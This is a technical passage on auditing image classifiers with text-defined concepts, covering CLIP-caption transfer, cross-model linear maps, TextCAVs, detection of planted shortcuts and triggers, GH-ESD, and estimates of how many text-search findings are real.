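A separate comparison suggests that much of the information loss in V1 happens when the language model condenses 15 captions into one description, rather than when it first captions the pictures. The researchers measured the similarity of each pair of neurons in two ways, using the predicted activity their top pictures produced and embeddings of the texts about them, and correlated the two sets of similarities. In V1 the correlation was 0.51 for the detailed captions but only 0.23 for the short descriptions. In V4 it was 0.36 for both.

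The researchers didn't show the new pictures to the monkeys, so all the responses to them are the twins' predictions. They also kept only the neurons that the twins predicted well, which were 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4. The 96% success rate in V4 therefore applies to only about half of the neurons recorded there, and the rest may be harder to describe.

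## Auditing vision models with text-defined concepts

An auditor usually wants to know when a model makes mistakes, and naming the model's units does not show this. The direct method is to collect pictures of every situation that matters and count the errors, but the situations that cause errors are often rare in the available pictures. If a classifier has learned to recognise water instead of waterbirds, a test set in which nearly every waterbird is on water won't reveal it. Sentences about ducks in bamboo forests are easier to get than photographs of ducks in bamboo forests, so researchers have tried testing vision models on text.

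### Testing an image classifier on sentences

The simplest case is a classifier that takes CLIP's image embeddings as input, because it also accepts CLIP's text embeddings. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, worked out when such a classifier should treat a picture and its caption alike. They prove that a linear classifier fitted by least squares, with a penalty on large weights, has the same loss on captions as on images under three conditions:

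- The difference between an image's embedding and its caption's embedding is the same vector $\mathbf{g}$ for every pair.
- $\mathbf{g}$ is perpendicular to the directions in which the embeddings vary.
- Apart from their component along $\mathbf{g}$, the image embeddings average to zero.

Under these conditions, a classifier with weights $\mathbf{w}$ scores every picture higher than its caption by the same amount, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{g}$. A fitted constant can replace this term, as in the medical classifiers described earlier. If training penalizes only the weights and not the constant, it therefore makes the term zero, and each caption gets the same score as its picture.

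Real embeddings meet the conditions better for categories than for individual images. On COCO, the average gap for a category had a cosine of 0.94 with the overall average gap. For individual image-text pairs, the cosine was 0.70 and the gap's length was 1.18. The part of the gap not captured by the constant vector is therefore about 0.84 long, compared with a length of 1 for the embeddings themselves.

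The transfer is therefore imperfect. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect 80 kinds of object in COCO photographs. Its F1 score, averaged over the objects, was 0.68 on images and 0.54 on captions. Centring both kinds of embedding raised the caption score to 0.62 and left the image score unchanged. If the three conditions had held exactly, centring would have made no difference. Some of the remaining loss may come from captions that don't mention every object.

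The researchers search for faults by listing attributes, combining them into sentences such as "a photo of a gull on the ocean", and averaging the probability that the classifier assigns to the right label. They tested this on classifiers with known faults. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of the waterbirds in the training pictures are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. In a dataset of drawn shapes, the training pictures contain only orange triangles and green squares.

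| Group | Predicted from text | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Landbirds on land | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Green triangles | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Orange squares | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Pink triangles | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Red triangles | 0.57 | 1.00 |

The predictions for birds were very accurate. For shapes, the text search found both real faults, but it also predicted that the classifier would fail on half of the pink triangles, when the classifier recognised nearly all of them. The paper counts pink triangles as a correct discovery because the training pictures contained no pink, but they are a false alarm if judged by the classifier's accuracy on images.

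The results also depended heavily on wording. For a classifier that judged the gender of faces, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy across groups was 0.10 with one plain sentence per group. It rose to 0.72 when the researchers used probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions, rewrote the sentences more fluently and averaged over several versions. They could measure this improvement only because they had labelled images of every group. An auditor who uses text because they lack such images cannot tell which sentences predict accuracy well.

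Generated pictures can be used instead of sentences. With 20 pictures per group from a 2022 image generator, correlations were 0.53 to 0.59 on the three datasets, compared with 0.68 to 0.79 for the best sentences. Newer generators would probably narrow the difference.

Sentences can also help repair a classifier's faults. When Zhang and colleagues continued training the bird classifier on text about the two groups it handled poorly, its accuracy rose from 32% to 56% on pictures of waterbirds on land, and from 65% to 83% on pictures of landbirds on water. This is good evidence that the sentences and the pictures share some of the directions the classifier relies on.

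### Carrying words into a model trained without text

To test a model trained without text, an auditor needs a linear map between its embeddings and CLIP's, like the one Canizales and colleagues use. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, examined how well such maps work. For a picture $x$ with embedding $f(x)$ in the audited model and $c(x)$ in CLIP, they find the matrix $W$ and the vector $\mathbf{b}$ that minimise the average of $\lVert W f(x)+\mathbf{b}-c(x)\rVert^2$. They then score the picture for a concept by the cosine between $Wf(x)+\mathbf{b}$ and the concept's text probe.

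The researchers fitted the map on ImageNet. With a standard image classifier, the scores detected 28 attributes of animals and objects with an AUROC of 0.8. Most models they tested did little better than chance at telling digits apart, probably because classifying ImageNet images rarely requires recognising digits. But most of them recognised colours better than CLIP did, even though CLIP's text encoder defined the concepts, so the scores reflect differences between the audited models and CLIP.

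*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) works in the opposite direction, training a map $h$ from CLIP into the audited model and a second map back. One part of the loss penalizes each map for differences between its output for an image and the target model's own embedding of that image. The other part penalizes any change in a vector after it passes through both maps. Only this second part uses sentences, because the audited model has no embeddings for them.

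The vector $h(\mathbf{t})$ then represents the phrase inside the audited model. As in Kim and colleagues' work on concept activation vectors, the question is how much a small step in this direction changes the score for a class. If the vector belongs to the last layer before the output, the class score is a weighted sum of that layer's numbers, and the answer is simply

$$S=\mathbf{w}_k\cdot h(\mathbf{t})$$

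where $\mathbf{w}_k$ contains the weights for class $k$. Once $h$ exists, an auditor can rank thousands of phrases for a class without using any pictures. Unless the auditor centres the text vectors first, their constant offset adds the same amount to $S$ for every phrase. This doesn't affect the ranking, but it means that a positive $S$ is not enough to show that the concept raises the class score.

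### What the map can lose or invent

A linear map between two models preserves only what can be predicted about one model's embeddings from the other's. Moayeri and colleagues found that for many pairs of models, the map explained more than 60% of the variation in the target embeddings, so up to 40% could be missing. Least squares also gives the most weight to whatever varies most across the training pictures. A mark that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays would hardly affect the fit, even though it is the kind of shortcut an auditor wants to find.

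Text-defined probes are also limited by the number of dimensions in each space. CLIP embeddings often have 512, while those of the widely used ResNet-50 classifier have 2,048. A linear map from CLIP to ResNet-50 then covers at most 512 independent directions, leaving at least 1,536 that no phrase can represent, however well the map fits. This may be why Moayeri and colleagues got better results mapping into CLIP than out of it.

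Mapping a model's embeddings into CLIP can make the model appear to represent a concept that it lacks. Suppose a model represents grass but not stripes, and stripes appear in half of the training pictures with grass and in no others. The best prediction of CLIP's stripes value from the model's embedding is then 0.5 for any picture with grass. A lion on grassland scores as high for stripes as a zebra does, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the model represents stripes. The opposite map, $h$, is safer here because CLIP represents grass separately from stripes, so $h$ can predict the model's embedding from grass alone.

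A linear map can also fail altogether. Jiang, Wang and colleagues' *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) audited small classifiers fine-tuned on biased data, using a linear map from CLIP into each one. The researchers compared the accuracy predicted from sentences with the model's actual accuracy on images and averaged the difference over the groups. They used Waterbirds, CelebA and NICO++, which shows animals, plants and vehicles in varied surroundings.

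| Data | Error with a linear map (points) | Error with the best small network (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 40.3 | 5.2 |
| CelebA | 29.3 | 3.6 |
| NICO++ | 64.8 | 17.6 |

Fine-tuning on a narrow task may change a model's embeddings so much that they are no longer close to a linear function of CLIP's. The networks used to map between the two had one or two hidden layers, and which worked better depended on the data. On CelebA, a network with one hidden layer was still off by about 21 points. The researchers needed labelled images of each group to choose a map, just as they did to choose the wording of the sentences.

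### Faults that researchers planted

The fairest tests use faults that researchers introduced deliberately, so the cause is known. Nicolson and colleagues trained two classifiers on chest X-rays. For one, they removed every patient who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. Every remaining patient with a collapsed lung had a device, so the classifier could learn to look for the device. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports by $S$ for "collapsed lung" and read the top 50.

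For the classifier with altered data, 44 of the 50 sentences referred to support devices and only 4% were relevant to a collapsed lung. For the ordinary classifier, 13 referred to devices and 56% were relevant. The method clearly detected the difference. But someone auditing only the ordinary classifier would have found 13 sentences about devices and couldn't have told whether they indicated a milder shortcut or noise. The researchers say irrelevant sentences could come from unexpected features that the classifier really uses, errors in the map, or noise in the gradients, but they could not separate these sources.

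*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder test. The organisers implanted 16 triggers in an image classifier. For example, a carrot in a picture could make the classifier label the picture "drum". Four of the triggers were secret, and competitors had to name them. Nicolson used TextCAVs to name all four (spoon, carrot, chair and potted plant), although these triggers worked on only 18% to 40% of pictures. One other entry also found all four, using an image generator trained to produce triggers.

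This result depended on the competitors knowing in advance that each trigger existed and which wrong answer it produced. To remove ordinary associations, Nicolson also compared the altered classifier with a clean ImageNet classifier, ranking concepts by how much more the altered one responded to them. Auditors seldom have a clean version of the model they are examining.

Across this contest and an earlier study, several methods helped people identify triggers that were objects or small patches, but triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, such as giving it the texture of wood grain or elephant skin, remained hard to find. Casper and colleagues suggest that current techniques may be unable to interpret style triggers or that people may be unable to recognise them. Text searches may have particular trouble with these triggers because captions rarely describe the texture of a whole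 picture. Zhang and colleagues also say that texture and orientation are hard to diagnose in words.

Text has a clear advantage when the images that would reveal a fault are missing. Jiang and colleagues asked a language model for attributes that might matter to a task and tested each one on the bird classifier through their map. They compared this method with Domino, which looks for groups of errors in labelled images. With a full set of images, the two methods were about equally good at picking out birds on the unusual background (precision was 0.95 for text and 1.0 for Domino, compared with 0.5 for guessing). When the images included no such birds, Domino's precision fell to 0.75, while the text method's stayed at 0.95.

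This measure is easy to score well on, however, because it counts only the proposed attribute that best matches each known fault. The method could propose 36 attributes per class, and wrong ones did not lower its score. For blond hair in CelebA, where only 1% of the training pictures showed blond men, the method correctly flagged "man" and "beard" but also flagged "blue" and "grin", which the researchers describe as either new biases or noise. They found that the classifier's accuracy was not low on the pictures closest to some flagged attributes.

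### Removing a suspected shortcut

Erasing a concept from a model's embeddings tests more directly whether the model relies on it. Zhao and colleagues did this for backgrounds in Waterbirds, using CLIP itself as the classifier. They decomposed the image embeddings into 50 directions without using text, then compared each direction with descriptions of the form "a landbird with a forest background". They treated a direction as a background and removed it if its best-matching descriptions shared a background but named different birds.

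Rebuilding CLIP's embeddings without some of the 50 directions raised its accuracy on its worst group of birds from 38.1% to 60.7%, and its overall accuracy from 84.8% to 89.6%. Rebuilding them from all 50 directions gave 39.0% on the worst group, so nearly all of that group's gain came from removing directions. A stricter control would remove the same number of directions at random. On CelebA, where the suspected shortcut was eyeglasses, accuracy on the worst group rose only from 74.2% to 75.1%, and rebuilding alone brought it to 74.9%.

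This method took its directions from images and used text only to sort them into birds and backgrounds. A phrase therefore didn't have to point in exactly the right direction, as it would have to if it were the probe.

Canizales and colleagues take concept directions from text and look for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to preserve a prediction, or whose removal changes it. Many of the resulting explanations were sensible, such as "harbour" for pictures of ships. But "fairy" and "coal" were among the five most widely applicable explanations for satellite images of annual crops, and "smoke", "rat" and "duck" together helped to explain why lakes were mistaken for forests. They suspect that poor linear maps contributed to implausible results for one type of classifier, but the satellite examples came from CLIP used as a classifier, so a map to another model is an unlikely cause.

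Removing the text vector for "fairy" shows that the classifier uses something along that direction, but not necessarily fairies, because the direction may overlap with others that matter for crops. Such accidental overlaps are likely because there are so many possible explanations. For one group of correctly classified cars, a version of the search found an average of about 1,600 minimal sets per picture.

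### Letting one model propose faults and another check them

Newer systems use language models to propose the faults and vision-language models to look for them in pictures. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *GH-ESD* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests why an object detector might fail, using both general knowledge and captions of sample pictures. Its suggestions are full descriptions, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL, then looks at each marked region of a picture and answers whether the description fits. The system turns the model's raw scores for the two possible answers into a number between 0 and 1:

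$$c=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

Finally, GH-ESD tests whether the detector's errors become more frequent as $c$ rises, and keeps the suggestion only if they do. It kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" but rejected "very distant cars", for which errors showed no consistent trend.

The researchers built a benchmark of more than 12,000 images in which experts defined the faults and annotators spent 1,500 hours marking examples. The 102 descriptions that GH-ESD produced for object detectors had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.90. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro both proposed the descriptions and judged whether each one matched an expert-defined fault. The annotators' marks provide a more independent check. Of the ten regions that GH-ESD ranked highest for each fault, 73% were marked as examples of that fault, compared with 63% for the best earlier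 method.

Even this figure may be optimistic for real audits. To create a clean benchmark, the researchers replaced the detectors' predictions with the correct answers except in the listed faults. A real detector also makes scattered errors, and some will match a wrong description by chance.

The checker examines only the faults that the proposer lists, so it cannot make up for an omission. Captions of actual pictures revealed some faults that Gemini had not proposed from general knowledge, and adding them raised the precision of the top ten from 0.62 to 0.73. But a model wrote those captions too, so a detail that neither model tends to mention could still be missed.

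The two models may also make the same false associations, since both probably learned from similar material on the web. The final test measures errors on real pictures with known answers, so it will usually reject a fault that doesn't exist, even if both models' associations suggest it. But GH-ESD can still mislabel a real weakness. Suppose the checker is asked whether a person hides part of a bicycle, and it answers yes whenever a person is near one. If the detector makes more errors in crowded scenes, its errors will rise with the checker's score, and GH-ESD will wrongly attribute them to people hiding bicycles.

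A repair experiment does not settle this. The researchers retrained a detector with extra weight on pictures that scored high for partly hidden bicycles, and its average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining. The weakness was evidently real, but the weighting used the same checker's scores, so the repair might have worked equally well if those scores tracked nearby people rather than hidden bicycles. A better test would have people list and mark faults without seeing the proposer's suggestions. If the checker did worse on the faults the proposer missed than on those it found, the two would share a blind spot.

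### How many findings are real

Auditors can easily test thousands of concepts with text, but most of those concepts will be unrelated to the model's errors. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 concepts, of which 10 are real faults, using a search that detects 80% of the real faults and wrongly flags 5% of the other concepts. The search flags 8 real faults and 0.05 × 990 = 49.5 false ones, so only 8 of about 58 findings are real.

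A second automatic check helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first check's. In the next table, both checks are assumed to have the same error rates. In the last row, half of the false alarms come from an association that both checks share, so those false alarms always pass the second check.

| Stage | Real faults remaining | False alarms remaining | Share of findings that are real |
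|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| Second check with independent mistakes | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| Second check that shares half of the false alarms | 6.4 | 26 | 20% |

Confirming a finding therefore requires some evidence besides another model's link between words and pictures. The obvious choice is the audited model's accuracy on real pictures, with people judging whether the concept is present. If a model is wrong on 10% of ordinary pictures and 30% of pictures with the concept, about 50 of each are enough to distinguish the difference from chance. Confirming 58 findings would take about 5,800 pictures, while testing all 1,000 concepts this way would take 100,000, so the text search is worthwhile as a filter even though most of its findings are wrong.

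Real pictures can confirm that a group is difficult for a model without showing why. For example, pictures of waterbirds on land also differ from other pictures in vegetation and light. Editing can separate these factors, for instance by replacing the water behind a duck with a field and leaving the duck unchanged. Since editing can leave traces that affect the model, the auditor should also replace the water with different water. If the prediction changes only when the water is removed, the model is probably relying on it.

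An auditor can estimate how often a search raises false alarms by running random concepts, phrases with no plausible connection to the task, through the same procedure and counting how many it flags. "Fairy" is in effect an accidental control of this kind for satellite images, and its appearance near the top of the list casts doubt on the other findings. To expect only one false alarm among 1,000 concepts, the auditor needs a threshold that about one control in 1,000 exceeds, and estimating that reliably takes several thousand controls. The controls should resemble the real candidates in length and style, because wording alone can change the scores. Random concepts will not expose false alarms caused by things that usually appear together, so edited pictures are still necessary.

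A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no faults. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model relies on a serious shortcut. If there is a 50% chance that the list of concepts includes that shortcut, and the search detects 80% of the faults on its list, the search will miss the shortcut 60% of the time. Finding nothing then lowers the probability of a shortcut only from 50% to about 38% (0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.5)).

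The 80% figure may be too high for faults that nobody planted, because researchers chose the planted ones (water, carrots and pacemakers) and all three are easy to name. A shortcut that a model learned by itself could be a faint tint or a camera's characteristic noise, and adding a thousand more ordinary phrases to the list would do little to help find it.
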